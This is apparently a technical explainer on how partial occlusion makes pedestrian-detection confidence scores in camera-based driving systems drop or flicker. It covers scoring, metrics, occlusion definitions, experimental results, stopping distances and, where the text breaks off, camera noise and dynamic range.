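# Confidence Swings in Camera-Based Driving Systems When Pedestrians Are Partly Hidden

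## From camera image to confidence score

A camera-based driving system finds other road users by running a neural network, called an object detector, on images from the vehicle's cameras. For each object, the detector returns a box marking its position in the image, a category such as pedestrian or car, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an overview from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, describes the score as a measure of how likely the category is to be correct, and gives braking and changing trajectory as examples of decisions that depend on the detector's output. However, the way a network computes the score doesn't guarantee that categories scored at 0.8 are correct eight times out of ten. Engineers have to test for this property, called calibration, separately.

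When a parked car, a wall or another person hides part of a pedestrian, the confidence score can fall within a few frames and then recover, even though the pedestrian was there throughout. Sometimes it falls so far that the system discards the detection. The harm depends on how long the swing lasts and how much road is left for braking.

### From sensor to planner

In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) used a typical camera set-up, recording street scenes in 31 European cities with a two-megapixel automotive camera behind the windshield at 20 frames per second. Its rolling shutter read out each image line by line instead of all at once. Each pixel of a colour sensor like this one records a single colour, so software first fills in the other two (debayering) and then corrects the lens distortion (rectification). The raw images were 16 bits deep, enough for 65,536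 brightness levels, which helps when a low sun and a dark doorway appear in the same image. For the published dataset, Braun and colleagues compressed the images to 8 bits, or 256 levels, along a logarithmic curve with separate settings for day and night. That curve determines how many of the 256 levels are available to show a person standing in the shadow of a van.

The detector then passes the image through layers of learned filters, which produce grids of numbers called feature maps. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) divide detectors into two families, based on what happens next, in *Occlusion Handling and Multi-Scale Pedestrian Detection Based on Deep Learning*. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region. Single-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD predict boxes and categories for the full image in one pass, which makes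 them faster. Both kinds produce many more candidate boxes than there are objects in the scene.

Each candidate gets a score. Inside the network the score starts as a logit, a number z with no upper or lower limit, and a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 4 becomes 0.98, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of 0 becomes 0.50. The curve is flat at the ends and steep in the middle, so the same loss of two units costs a very confident detection 0.10 and a moderately confident one 0.38. (Some detectors use a related function, the softmax, which makes the scores of all categories add up to 1.)

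The detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same person. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If one pedestrian stands mostly behind another, their boxes overlap heavily, and as Li and colleagues point out, the procedure may delete a correct box as a duplicate. A person can disappear from the output this way even if their box has a high score. Some newer detectors, including the DETR family, don't use non-maximum suppression.

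A detection threshold removes detections with low confidence scores. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at 0.20 for detecting stop signs. They chose this value for that one scenario and warn against reading it as a general safety standard. They think a vehicle at higher speed would need a much higher threshold than a warehouse robot. A tracker links the remaining detections across frames into tracks, each of which records one object's estimated position and speed. Planning software uses the tracks to decide whether the vehicle brakes, steers or carries on.

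### Counting hits and misses

Researchers evaluate a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. They measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection with the right category and an IoU above a chosen limit, often 0.5, is a true positive. Any other detection is a false positive, and a labelled person without a matching detection is a missed detection. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives, and recall is the share of labelled people that the detector found.

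An example frame has three labelled pedestrians. The first stands in the open, and the detector draws a box around her with a score of 0.90 and an IoU of 0.85. The second stands behind a parked car. His labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high because the annotator estimated where his feet are, but the detector's box stops at the bonnet and covers only the upper 60 pixels, so the IoU is 0.60. Its score is 0.40. The detector misses the third pedestrian, and it also draws a box around a litter bin with a score of 0.70.

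With a detection threshold of 0.5, this frame yields one true positive, one false positive and two missed detections. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the detection of the man behind the car a true positive and leaves one miss, although the network's output is unchanged. Average precision avoids this dependence on an arbitrary threshold by ranking all detections by score and averaging the precision over the rising levels of recall. For this frame it is 0.56 at an IoU limit of 0.5. Most current work uses a version of mean average precision (mAP) that repeats the calculation for ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95 and takes the mean. The man's box fails at every limit above 0.60 and the woman's fails at 0.90 and 0.95, giving the frame an mAP of 0.33.

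A low mAP can come from missed people or from loosely fitting boxes, which have very different consequences when a vehicle is deciding whether to stop. Fraunhofer similarly objects to single averaged metrics because they reveal little or nothing about a model's weak points. Many pedestrian benchmarks instead use the log-average miss rate, which is the share of labelled people missed, averaged over threshold settings that allow between one false positive per hundred images and one per image.

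How accurate pedestrian detection must be depends on whether a driver is also watching the road. For driver assistance, Braun and colleagues consider about 90% correct detections acceptable if there are essentially no false alarms. That standard relies on an attentive driver, which a fully self-driving car doesn't have.

### What counts as hidden

The occlusion level is the share of an object's camera-facing surface that something in front of it hides. An object such as a car, tree or traffic sign may hide part of a pedestrian. Another pedestrian may also do so, which adds the problem of overlapping boxes. Pedestrians can also hide parts of their own bodies, for example with an arm across the chest or, in a side view, with one leg in front of the other. Benchmarks have mostly ignored this last case, called self-occlusion, and label such a person as fully visible.

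Most pedestrians in city traffic are partly hidden at some point. In *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues analysed the Caltech dataset, for which they had annotated 250,000 video frames from drives through greater Los Angeles. The frames show about 2,300 different pedestrians, over 70% of whom were occluded in at least one frame. Of all the pedestrians, 53% were partly hidden in some frames, 19% were partly hidden in every frame, and 29% stayed in full view throughout. Because obstacles stand on the ground, they hide the feet first and usually leave the head in view. When Dollár and colleagues sorted the visible regions into 126 possible shapes, seven shapes covered nearly 97% of the cases.

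They calculated the percentage of each person that was hidden by drawing one box around the visible part and another around the full body as the annotator imagined it, then subtracting the ratio of visible area to full area from one. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) used a stricter procedure. Annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the point midway between the feet, and software built a full-body box around it with a fixed width-to-height ratio of 0.41. The visible box came from existing pixel-level outlines. The paper defines its "occlusion ratio" as visible area over full area, which is really the visible share. KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, has only verbal grades of occlusion and no percentages.

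Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022), in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*, set the definitions side by side:

| Dataset | Occlusion levels | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | partial 1–35%, heavy 35–80% | visible box against estimated full box |
| CityPersons | "reasonable" up to 35%, heavy 35–75% | visible box against full box of fixed proportions |
| EuroCity Persons | low 10–40%, moderate 40–80%, strong over 80% | annotator's estimate |
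| KITTI | "fully visible", "partially occluded", "difficult to see" | annotator's judgement |

A pedestrian who is 38% hidden is in the heavy occlusion group in Caltech and CityPersons but in the low group in EuroCity Persons. At 78%, the same person is still in the heavy group in Caltech, but is in the moderate group in EuroCity Persons and outside the heavy group in CityPersons. A miss rate "under heavy occlusion" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the dataset, and the numbers would not be comparable even if the limits were equal. Zhang and colleagues found that over 60% of pedestrians in Caltech are fully visible, against under 30% in CityPersons, so the two groups that share the 35% limit contain quite different mixtures of pedestrians. Distance, lighting and weather also vary along with occlusion, and a benchmark result does not separate their effects.

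Boxes are also a crude way to measure how much of a person is hidden. If a lamp post hides a strip down the middle of someone, the tightest box around the visible parts is almost as large as the box around the whole person, so the computed occlusion is close to zero.

Gilroy and colleagues propose calculating how much of a pedestrian is hidden instead of relying on an annotator's guess. A keypoint detector first locates 17 points on the body, such as the nose, shoulders, elbows, hips, knees and ankles, and gives each a visibility score. A point counts as visible if its score reaches a threshold and it lies inside the outline of the pedestrian produced by a second network, Mask R-CNN. These points determine which body parts are visible; an upper leg, for example, counts only if both hip and knee are visible. Each part has a fixed share of the body's surface, adapted from the "rule of nines"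 that doctors use to estimate the extent of burns, for a body seen from one side: 9% for the head, 18% each for the upper and lower torso, 4.5% for each upper or lower arm and 9% for each upper or lower leg. A pedestrian whose knees and ankles are behind a car therefore counts as 36% hidden, because neither leg is counted as visible. If the bonnet covers the hips too, the figure rises to 54%.

Gilroy and colleagues checked their method's output by eye on 320 images. On another 200, they pasted obstacles over fully visible people and counted how many pixels disappeared. Their method matched the pixel count more closely than the CityPersons procedure did. The result is credible, but the comparison is not fully independent because Mask R-CNN produced the pixel count and is also part of the method under test. The method also fails where its two networks fail, for instance with motion blur, low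 resolution or clothing that blends into the background. Its main advantage is repeatability. Fraunhofer suggests that a manufacturer might restrict a pedestrian detector to people who are, for example, less than 50% concealed, and such a limit is useful only if two people measuring the same image get the same number.

### Three kinds of variation

Confidence scores vary for different reasons, and studies that sound alike often measure different kinds of variation. Benchmarks capture how one detector's scores vary across images of many pedestrians, some more hidden than others. A detector's scores for a single pedestrian can also vary between successive frames, a twentieth or a thirtieth of a second apart. Finally, different detectors can give different scores for the same frame.

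Good benchmark results are weak evidence that confidence scores are steady from frame to frame, because most benchmarks sample video too sparsely to show it. Braun and colleagues kept every 80th frame of their recordings, one every four seconds. Researchers who work with Caltech usually take every 30th frame, one per second. A collapse in score that lasts less than half a second can fall entirely between two samples. The full Caltech video still shows the cause of such a collapse. Dollár and colleagues note that during an occlusion, the full-body box stays fairly constant while the visible box may change rapidly.

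Models can give the same pedestrian very different confidence scores. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) includes an image of one occluded pedestrian on which Faster R-CNN returned four detections and SSD returned 84. One detection from each model was correct, and the rest were false positives. Faster R-CNN gave the correct box a score of 0.88, while SSD gave it 0.22 (0.20 in the paper's running text). A detection threshold of 0.3 would therefore keep Faster R-CNN's detection of the pedestrian but discard SSD's.

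To measure this kind of disagreement, Vassilev and colleagues run five detectors on each image, set any score below 0.20 to zero, and compute the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. They use the standard deviation as a rough substitute for the uncertainty that the individual models do not output. It does not measure flicker, because the models can disagree by the same amount in every frame while each model's score stays steady. The five scores can also drop together when a car blocks the view, which leaves the standard deviation small when uncertainty matters most. Their tests also use stop signs, which, unlike pedestrians, have a fixed shape and do not move.

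### How much road a late detection costs

Stopping distance is the distance covered during the reaction plus the distance covered while braking. Vassilev and colleagues compute it as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. The result is in metres. At 30 mph (48.29 km/h) with a reaction time of 1 s, the vehicle covers 13.4 m before the brakes act. On dry asphalt, with a friction of 0.75, braking takes another 12.4 m, for a total of about 25.8 m. On wet asphalt with a friction of 0.25 the total is 50.7 m.

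The second term comes from ordinary mechanics. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) gives it as v² / (2μg), where v is speed in metres per second, μ is friction and g is gravity. Converting the speed to km/h gives a constant of 254, which the American state highway officials' road-design manual, AASHTO (1994), also uses. Rounding it to 250 lengthens the braking distance by under 2%. AASHTO also adds the slope of the road to the friction when the road runs uphill and subtracts it when the road runs downhill. A 5% descent adds less than a metre to the braking distance in the dry example and about 9 m in the wet one.

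The wet value of 0.25 is pessimistic. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service* lists 0.4 to 0.5 for wet asphalt or concrete, which would reduce the total to between 32 and 37 m. Caution is still reasonable, because AASHTO's design values have to cover road surfaces near the end of their useful lives.

The detector affects the vehicle's reaction time. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) notes that classifying and tracking a newly visible road user may take 0.4 s or less, but assumes a reaction time of one second because the reaction lasts until the brakes respond. Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 s for automated vehicles on California roads, with a standard deviation of 0.54 s. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the vehicle moves 0.67 m between frames. If a sharp drop in the confidence score delays the response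 by half a second, the vehicle travels 6.7 m during the delay, a quarter of the dry stopping distance.

The formula also determines the size at which a detector has to recognise people. With the camera that Dollár and colleagues used, a person 1.8 m tall appears about 1,800 / d pixels high at a distance of d metres. This gives 70 pixels at the dry stopping distance and 35 at the pessimistic wet one. Newer cameras show the person in more pixels, but a parked car can still hide the person's lower half.

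## How hiding part of a person changes the score

When a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the detector's filters for shoes, knees or the gap between two legs no longer respond, and the image shows a wheel and a painted door where the legs should be. The network computes the score from the features of the whole region, so misleading features from the car affect it too. *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a review of the field, reports that the features of a mostly hidden person look more like background than like a person, and that the score drops below the detection threshold.

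In a crowd, the misleading features come from other people. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), a paper on a small detector for crowded scenes, compares maps of the image areas that different networks respond to most strongly. In the baseline network, the responses to neighbouring pedestrians tend to merge into a blob, and people behind obstacles or at the edge of the image produce a weak response or none. These maps are individual examples, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

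Networks are also trained on few examples of heavily hidden people. In *Improving Occlusion and Hard Negative Handling for Single-Stage Pedestrian Detectors*, Noh, Lee and colleagues divided each labelled person in the Caltech and CityPersons training sets into a grid of 18 cells and recorded which were visible. They left out anyone who was at least 80% hidden. Every cell was visible for 81% of the remaining 125,623 people in Caltech and 58% of the 15,371 in CityPersons. Because obstacles usually hide the legs first, the images show many torsos above car bonnets but very few legs below a hidden torso.

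How far the score falls also depends on where it starts, because the sigmoid curve is steepest in the middle. Suppose hiding part of a body lowers the logit by 1.5. A person who started at a logit of 1 goes from 0.73 to 0.38, and a threshold of 0.5 would discard the detection. A person who started at 5 only goes from 0.99 to 0.97. But if a car kept hiding more of that second person in strips, and each strip lowered the logit by another 1.5, the score would go from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.88, 0.62 and then 0.27. Real networks don't subtract a fixed amount for each body part, but the score of someone who is already half hidden is often near the steep part of the curve, where hiding a few more centimetres behind the bonnet can change it a lot.

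### A box over the chest, a wall over the legs

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, measured how much the score fell when they partly covered visible pedestrians. They trained a small version of YOLO on KITTI, then wrote a program that pasted an obstacle over every labelled pedestrian in the test images and scaled it to the person's size. The obstacle was either a cardboard box over the upper body, as if the person were carrying it, or a brick wall from the waist down. The rest of the image stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the overlay. The comparison used 314 images with pedestrians.

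| Test images | Mean confidence score | Pedestrian mAP | Frames that lost the detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.844 | 0.874 | – |
| Lower body hidden | 0.81 | 0.817 | 1.0% |
| Upper body hidden | 0.704 | 0.791 | 8.3% |
| Greyscale | 0.816 | 0.814 | 14.3% |
| Greyscale, upper body hidden | 0.698 | 0.784 | 26.8% |

Henriksson and colleagues count a detection as lost if the network returned nothing or if the score differed by more than 50% from the score on the original image. Some "lost" pedestrians may therefore still have scored high enough to pass a low detection threshold. A drop too small to count as a loss may also take a score below the threshold.

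Covering the upper body with a box lowered the score in about 80% of the images. The drop was usually modest, but in a few images the score collapsed. In one odd case, the network missed a pedestrian standing next to a small red car in the original image but detected the same person once the box was in place.

For the greyscale test, Henriksson and colleagues removed the colour but kept three identical channels so that the network could read the images without modification. They report that 14.3% of frames lost their detection, but that confidence fell by only 0.05 on average. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if each of those frames lost more than 0.5, they alone would lower the average by more than 0.07. The averages probably leave out frames in which the network found nobody, which would make the mean scores in the table too favourable. Combining greyscale with a hidden upper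 body eliminated 26.8% of the detections, slightly more than the sum of the two separate losses. However, none of the networks had trained on grey images, so the test measures the effect of unfamiliar input as well as the value of colour.

Henriksson and colleagues also trained two half-body networks, one on boxes around each pedestrian's upper half and one on boxes around the lower half. On unmodified images their mean scores were 0.803 and 0.801, not far below the full-body network's 0.844. With the upper body covered, the lower-half network averaged 0.766, compared with 0.704 for the full-body network, and gave the higher score in 60% of the samples. With the lower body covered, the upper-half network averaged 0.764, below the full-body network's 0.81, and gave the higher score in only 19.7% of the samples.

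Each half-body network lost some confidence even when the obstacle covered only the other half of the person. The lower-half network's confidence fell from 0.801 to 0.766 when the cardboard box covered the upper body, which suggests that it also uses the area around the lower body. With the upper body covered, switching to greyscale lowered the upper-half network's mean score from 0.532 to 0.403 but raised its mAP from 0.584 to 0.768. This result looks doubtful, and the paper doesn't explain it.

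Running three networks on every image takes a lot of computation, so Henriksson and colleagues suggest using the half-body networks only when the full-body score is low. They also suggest treating a large disagreement between the two halves as a sign that something is hiding the person.

The experiment gives good evidence that hiding part of a person lowers the score, but weaker evidence of how much it would do so on a road. Pasted obstacles have unnatural edges and lighting, and a network may react to these as strongly as to the hidden part of the body. All the tests used single images, so they can't show how the score changes while someone walks behind a car. The box always covered the upper body and the wall always covered the lower body, so the tests can't separate the effect of the obstacle from the effect of which half was hidden. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the upper body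 is considerably more important for detection, but covering each half with the same obstacle would have tested this better.

### Whether the upper body matters more than the legs

A much larger study found the opposite. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 34,720 images from the EuroCity Persons recordings, with labels showing which of 17 body points were visible on each of 194,909 pedestrians. For each point, it compared the miss rate when that point was hidden with the miss rate when it was visible. At a detection threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 higher for an eye, ear or nose.

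The figure for the head is weak evidence of how covering the head affects detection. The labels mark a point as hidden even when the person's own body hides it, so someone facing away from the camera is labeled as having a hidden nose even when the head is in full view. About 30% of the pedestrians faced away, and the detectors found them more reliably than people facing the camera. A hidden ankle, by contrast, often means that a car or wall covers much of the legs.

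The way boxes are drawn probably explains another part of the difference. Two of the eight detectors were YOLOv12 networks trained only on COCO, a general image collection whose boxes enclose just the visible part of an object. If a wall hides a person up to the waist, a tight box around the rest covers about half of the full-body box, so the overlap is near or below the IoU limit of 0.5. The evaluation can then record a miss even though the network detected the person with a high score. In both networks, a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by about 33 points. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the smaller network further on CityPersons, which has full-body boxes, the increase fell to 20.9 points.

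In the two most accurate detectors, hiding legs and hiding shoulders had almost the same effect. A hidden left ankle added 6.4 points to Cascade R-CNN's miss rate and a hidden left shoulder added 5.2. For F2DNet, the increases were 11.7 and 9.3 points. But in two other detectors trained for pedestrians, ALFNet and MGAN, hidden ankles raised the miss rate about twice as much as hidden shoulders, so box fit can't be the full explanation.

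Gilroy and colleagues divided the people in their test images into 568 with the head visible and 252 with the head hidden. Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD all performed worse in both groups as occlusion increased. This is evidence that a visible head is not enough for a detector. The amount of the body that is hidden matters in all three studies, but which parts matter most seems to depend on the detector, its training data and the kind of obstacle.

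### From fully visible to almost fully hidden

The head analysis was part of a larger comparison in which Gilroy and colleagues tested seven detectors on 820 people in 724 images, who were 0 to 99% hidden. Some obstacles were in the original photographs and others were pasted in. All seven detectors were trained on COCO, and none had special training for hidden pedestrians.

For most of the detectors, the share of people correctly detected began to drop markedly once more than 50% of the body was hidden. RetinaNet was already getting worse at 30%, while SSD and its lighter version, SSDlite, did not drop markedly until about 60%. These figures are approximate because some of the ten occlusion bands contain only 55 people, which gives a detection rate of 50% a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

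CenterNet, which locates an object's centre and then estimates its size, had the best overall mAP at 0.533. SSDlite followed at 0.464, and RetinaNet came last at 0.361. Mask R-CNN did best above 80% occlusion, and also came first when Gilroy and colleagues ran the same detectors on KITTI, so the ranking depends on the test images as well as the networks.

The SSD detectors found the most heavily hidden people, but they did so by proposing far more boxes, with roughly 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN or R-FCN. SSDlite could still come second because mAP ranks detections by score, and low-ranked false positives hardly affect it. A vehicle that lowered its confidence threshold enough to gain SSD's extra detections would also have to deal with the false positives.

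The slow start and later drop are consistent with scores falling along the sigmoid curve and below a threshold. They don't prove it, because a detection with a high score can also fail if its box fits badly. Gilroy and colleagues mostly report detection rates and mAP, not the scores of individual people.

### Why 0.5 means different things in different detectors

In the image where Faster R-CNN gave a hidden pedestrian 0.88 and SSD gave the same person about 0.2, it would be a mistake to conclude that Faster R-CNN had four times as much evidence. Detectors learn their scores from different targets. Noh and colleagues set out the formulas for two of them. For a candidate box that matches a labelled person, training tries to minimise

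YOLOv2: (IoU − score)²

SSD: −log(score)

YOLOv2 learns to predict how well its box overlaps the true one, while SSD learns to push the score towards 1 for any box that matches a person. If a car hides a pedestrian's feet, the network has to estimate where the box should end, and will often be wrong. This alone can lower a YOLOv2 score, even if the visible half clearly shows a person.

The ratio of background to person examples in training also affects a detector's confidence scores. Noh and colleagues used three background boxes for every person box with SSD and ten with their other detectors. A network trained on a higher proportion of background tends to give lower scores when the evidence is ambiguous.

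Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results show how much the scales differ in practice. They calculated the overall miss rate of each detector at several detection thresholds:

| Detector | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv12-S | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |
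| CSP | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| MGAN | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

YOLOv12-S misses fewer than half as many people as MGAN at a threshold of 0.25, but many more at 0.75. Hardly any of the pedestrians that MGAN finds have scores between those thresholds, whereas YOLOv12-S gives 42% of all pedestrians a score in that range. A moderate loss of confidence would thus make YOLOv12-S drop many people whom MGAN would either keep or have missed anyway. The table leaves out false positives, which a low threshold would increase, so it can't show which threshold is best, but it does show that engineers have to choose one separately for each detector. This difference between detectors also complicates averaging their scores, as Vassilev and colleagues do, because equal scores need not represent equal evidence.

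### Whether a low score reveals occlusion

A low score does not necessarily mean that something is blocking the view. Distance, darkness and an unusual posture can also lower a score, and some detectors' scores hardly respond to occlusion at all. *A Review of Occluded Objects Detection in Real Complex Scenarios*, by Ruan, Cui and colleagues, describes a method that does infer occlusion from a low score, treating a vehicle as blocked from view when the recognition rate of a YOLOv3 detector falls below a set limit.

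*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested three detectors on scenes in which clutter hides an object from a robot. The scores of OWLv2 and SAM 3 partly followed how much of the object was visible (correlations of 0.45 and 0.25), but Grounding DINO's did not (0.00). Under heavy occlusion, almost none of the confident detections from any of the three were on the right object. The scenes showed cans on a cluttered surface, not pedestrians in traffic, and these detectors search for whatever a user names instead of a fixed list of categories. Still, the result shows that a detector's score can stay steady when its box is around the wrong object.

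In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) look for occlusion without using the score. They estimate a pedestrian's distance in two ways from the same camera image. The first uses the height of the detected box, which ideally spans the whole body even when a car hides the legs. The second uses another network to estimate the depth of every pixel, then takes the nearest surface inside the box. The two estimates agree when the pedestrian is in the open. In one KITTI image, the estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 m for a visible pedestrian but 20.8 and 13.6 m for a partly hidden one, because the nearest surface belonged to the obstacle.

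Ranking pedestrians by this disagreement rated a randomly chosen heavily hidden person as more occluded than a randomly chosen visible one 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For partly hidden people, the figure was 78%. The method works less well on detections with low scores, where it would be most useful, and it can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian altogether. Onyenweaku and colleagues have not tested it at night, in rain or in dense crowds. On a recording from their own robot, it did no better than flagging the smallest boxes.

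### Training networks to find hidden people

The simplest way to prepare a network for partly hidden people is to hide parts of the people in its training images. Some methods erase a rectangle, while Hide-and-Seek removes scattered patches and GridMask removes a regular pattern of squares. The network's structure stays the same, but the network has to learn to recognise people from the parts still visible.

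Onyenweaku and colleagues trained YOLOv8x three times with each method. On KITTI, GridMask raised mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 by 0.041 for hard cases and 0.009 overall. On CityPersons, Hide-and-Seek changed it by only −0.004 for hard cases and +0.001 overall. One possible reason is that they applied the masks only where more than half of the person stayed visible, which added no training examples of heavily hidden people. An erased patch also lacks the features of a real car that can mislead a detector. *RE-YOLOv5*, a paper on detecting hidden road objects, describes a more targeted method called BBCNet, which uses an added network to identify occluded regions and adversarial training to make the detector handle them. The reported improvement was for vehicles, not pedestrians.

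Part scores go back to detectors from before deep learning, which treated a pedestrian as a set of parts that could each be visible or hidden. Noh and colleagues added this idea to four single-stage detectors. For every candidate box, the network also estimates which cells of a grid show part of a person, and combines these estimates into a part score. The examples they publish match the formula

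new score = √(original score × part score)

A detection's score rises whenever its part score is higher than its original score. A pedestrian with an original score of 0.20 and a part score of 0.62 gets a final score of 0.35, and one with 0.44 and 0.85 gets 0.61. Scores also rise this way for boxes that don't contain a person. Among the reported failure cases, which mix false detections with labelling errors, one score rose from 0.22 to 0.40.

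The benefit depended on the detector. One version, which takes the highest part score from a grid of ten cells, reduced the log-average miss rate for heavily hidden people in Caltech from 63.7% to 56.6% with SqueezeDet+, from 57.6% to 53.9% with YOLOv2 and from 53.8% to 50.0% with SSD. With DSSD, the strongest of the four detectors, it increased the miss rate from 44.1% to 49.8%. Other versions did better on DSSD, but none reduced its miss rate for heavily hidden people by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point.

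Some detectors learn to draw two boxes, one around the full body and one around the visible part. The network can then base more of its decision on the visible region, where features of the object in front interfere less, and comparing the two boxes gives an estimate of the occlusion level. But annotators have to draw both boxes for every person in the training data. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists published results on CityPersons, including those of two detectors that use visible-body boxes. For heavily hidden people, Beta R-CNN has a log-average miss rate of 47.1% and PRNet has 53.3%. CSP, which has no special treatment of occlusion, falls between them at 49.3%. The three networks differ in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much accuracy the visible-body box adds.

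Attention mechanisms multiply the feature maps by learned weights, so that visible body regions count for more and the obstacle for less. Ruan and colleagues describe versions that learn these weights using segmentation masks, which mark the pixels belonging to a person, and say that this adds no computation when the detector is in use. Independent tests have been less encouraging. When Onyenweaku and colleagues added an attention module called POPAM to a small YOLOv8 network, mAP fell by 0.030 overall and by 0.055 for hard cases. They trained it only once and don't claim that attention fails in general. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests of eight detectors, MGAN, which uses mask-guided attention and was designed for hidden pedestrians, had the highest miss rate at a threshold of 0.25.

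For crowds, researchers have changed the loss, the quantity minimised in training. RepLoss adds a penalty when a predicted box shifts towards a neighbouring person. It leaves the network's structure and speed unchanged and acts on the position of the box, so any effect on the score is indirect. Noh and colleagues compared RepLoss with DSSD plus their own additions on CityPersons. RepLoss had a lower miss rate on the "reasonable" group, which is at most 35% hidden (13.2% against 16.8%), but a higher one on heavily hidden people (56.9% against 48.5%). Feifel and colleagues list 52.9% for RepLoss on heavily hidden people, four percentage points below Noh and colleagues' figure for the same method.

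The network in *DensePed-Lite* accounts for uncertainty when it scores a candidate, to avoid discarding real people who are barely visible. In the published examples, it responds confidently to people behind obstacles, while the baseline barely responds.

### How accurate detectors are now

Henriksson and colleagues used a small network, and the detectors in Gilroy and colleagues' comparison are even older. Newer networks miss fewer people, but they still miss hidden pedestrians far more often than visible ones. In Onyenweaku and colleagues' 2026 tests, YOLOv8x missed 3% of visible pedestrians on KITTI, 10% of partly hidden ones and 27% of largely hidden ones. It had trained on images from the same dataset, which makes detection easier than on an unfamiliar street. When it found largely hidden people, 15% of its boxes were more than a tenth too short, compared with 1% for visible people.

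In Feifel and colleagues' list of CityPersons results, F2DNet has the lowest miss rate for heavily hidden people, at 32.6%, compared with 8.7% for the "reasonable" group. Most of the older detectors have rates between 44% and 53% for the heavily hidden group, which includes everyone who is more than 35% hidden. The paper appeared online in 2025, but the newest detector in its list dates from 2022. These log-average miss rates cover a range of strict threshold settings, so 32.6% on CityPersons doesn't mean that F2DNet is worse than a YOLOv8x that misses 27% on KITTI.

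Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often newer networks miss partly hidden people on a third dataset. On average, 39% of the labelled body points are hidden. If that share also holds for ankles, YOLOv12-X at a threshold of 0.25 misses about 39% of people with a hidden left ankle and 6% of the others, although some of those misses are probably badly fitting boxes. Cascade R-CNN misses about 9% and 3%. It is the older design, but it had trained on several large collections of images before CityPersons. Its lower miss rates suggest that varied training data may help with hidden people at least as much as a new architecture does.

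Feifel and colleagues object to occlusion groups as a measure of safety. A benchmark counts a missed person in a distant crowd the same as one in front of the vehicle, and the rules for the "reasonable" group can exclude people close to the car. They propose counting errors separately for people hidden by objects, people hidden by other people, and clearly visible people in the foreground. They define the foreground by the distance an emergency braking system needs at 30 km/h, which they put at 22 m. In their images, a person at that distance is about 190 pixels high.

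Accuracy can also change sharply with location. Onyenweaku and colleagues labelled 350 street images from Lagos, Nigeria, and tested their detectors on them without further training. The mAP of the network trained on KITTI fell from 0.88 on its own test set to 0.45 on the Lagos images, while that of the network trained on CityPersons went from 0.72 to 0.74. The Lagos images have no occlusion labels, so it's unclear how much of the KITTI network's drop came from hidden people.

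## How light, glare and weather change the score

The same network can give a pedestrian behind a parked car a high score at noon and a low one at dusk, even when the car hides the same amount of the person. The score drops because the person stands out less from the surroundings in the dusk image.

### From photons to brightness levels

Each pixel in a camera sensor collects photons during an exposure. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel's count, if it averages N, varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. In daylight, with 10,000 photons, this noise is 1% of the signal. If a dark coat at night sends 25 photons to a pixel and the wall behind it sends 30, the difference between coat and wall is no larger than the noise. A large shape can still stand out because the detector's filters combine many pixels, but small parts such as a forearm disappear sooner as the light fades.

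A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. With the camera that Dollár and colleagues used, a person 20 m away is about 90 pixels high and 37 wide. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, an exposure of 1/30 s blurs that person sideways by about 12 pixels. At 1/500 s the blur is under one pixel, but the sensor collects only a seventeenth of the light. Raising the gain (the ISO setting) brightens the image without a longer exposure, but it amplifies the random variation in the photon count along with the signal, so a pedestrian's coat stands out no better against the wall behind it.

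Dynamic range is the ratio between the most charge a pixel can hold and the noise that remains in complete darkness. A pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and has a noise floor of 5 electrons covers a range of 2,000 to 1. Brightness on a street with a low sun and a shaded doorway can span 100,000 to 1, so a single exposure loses detail in either the brightest or the darkest areas. Overexposed pixels all have the same maximum value, and underexposed ones contain mostly noise.

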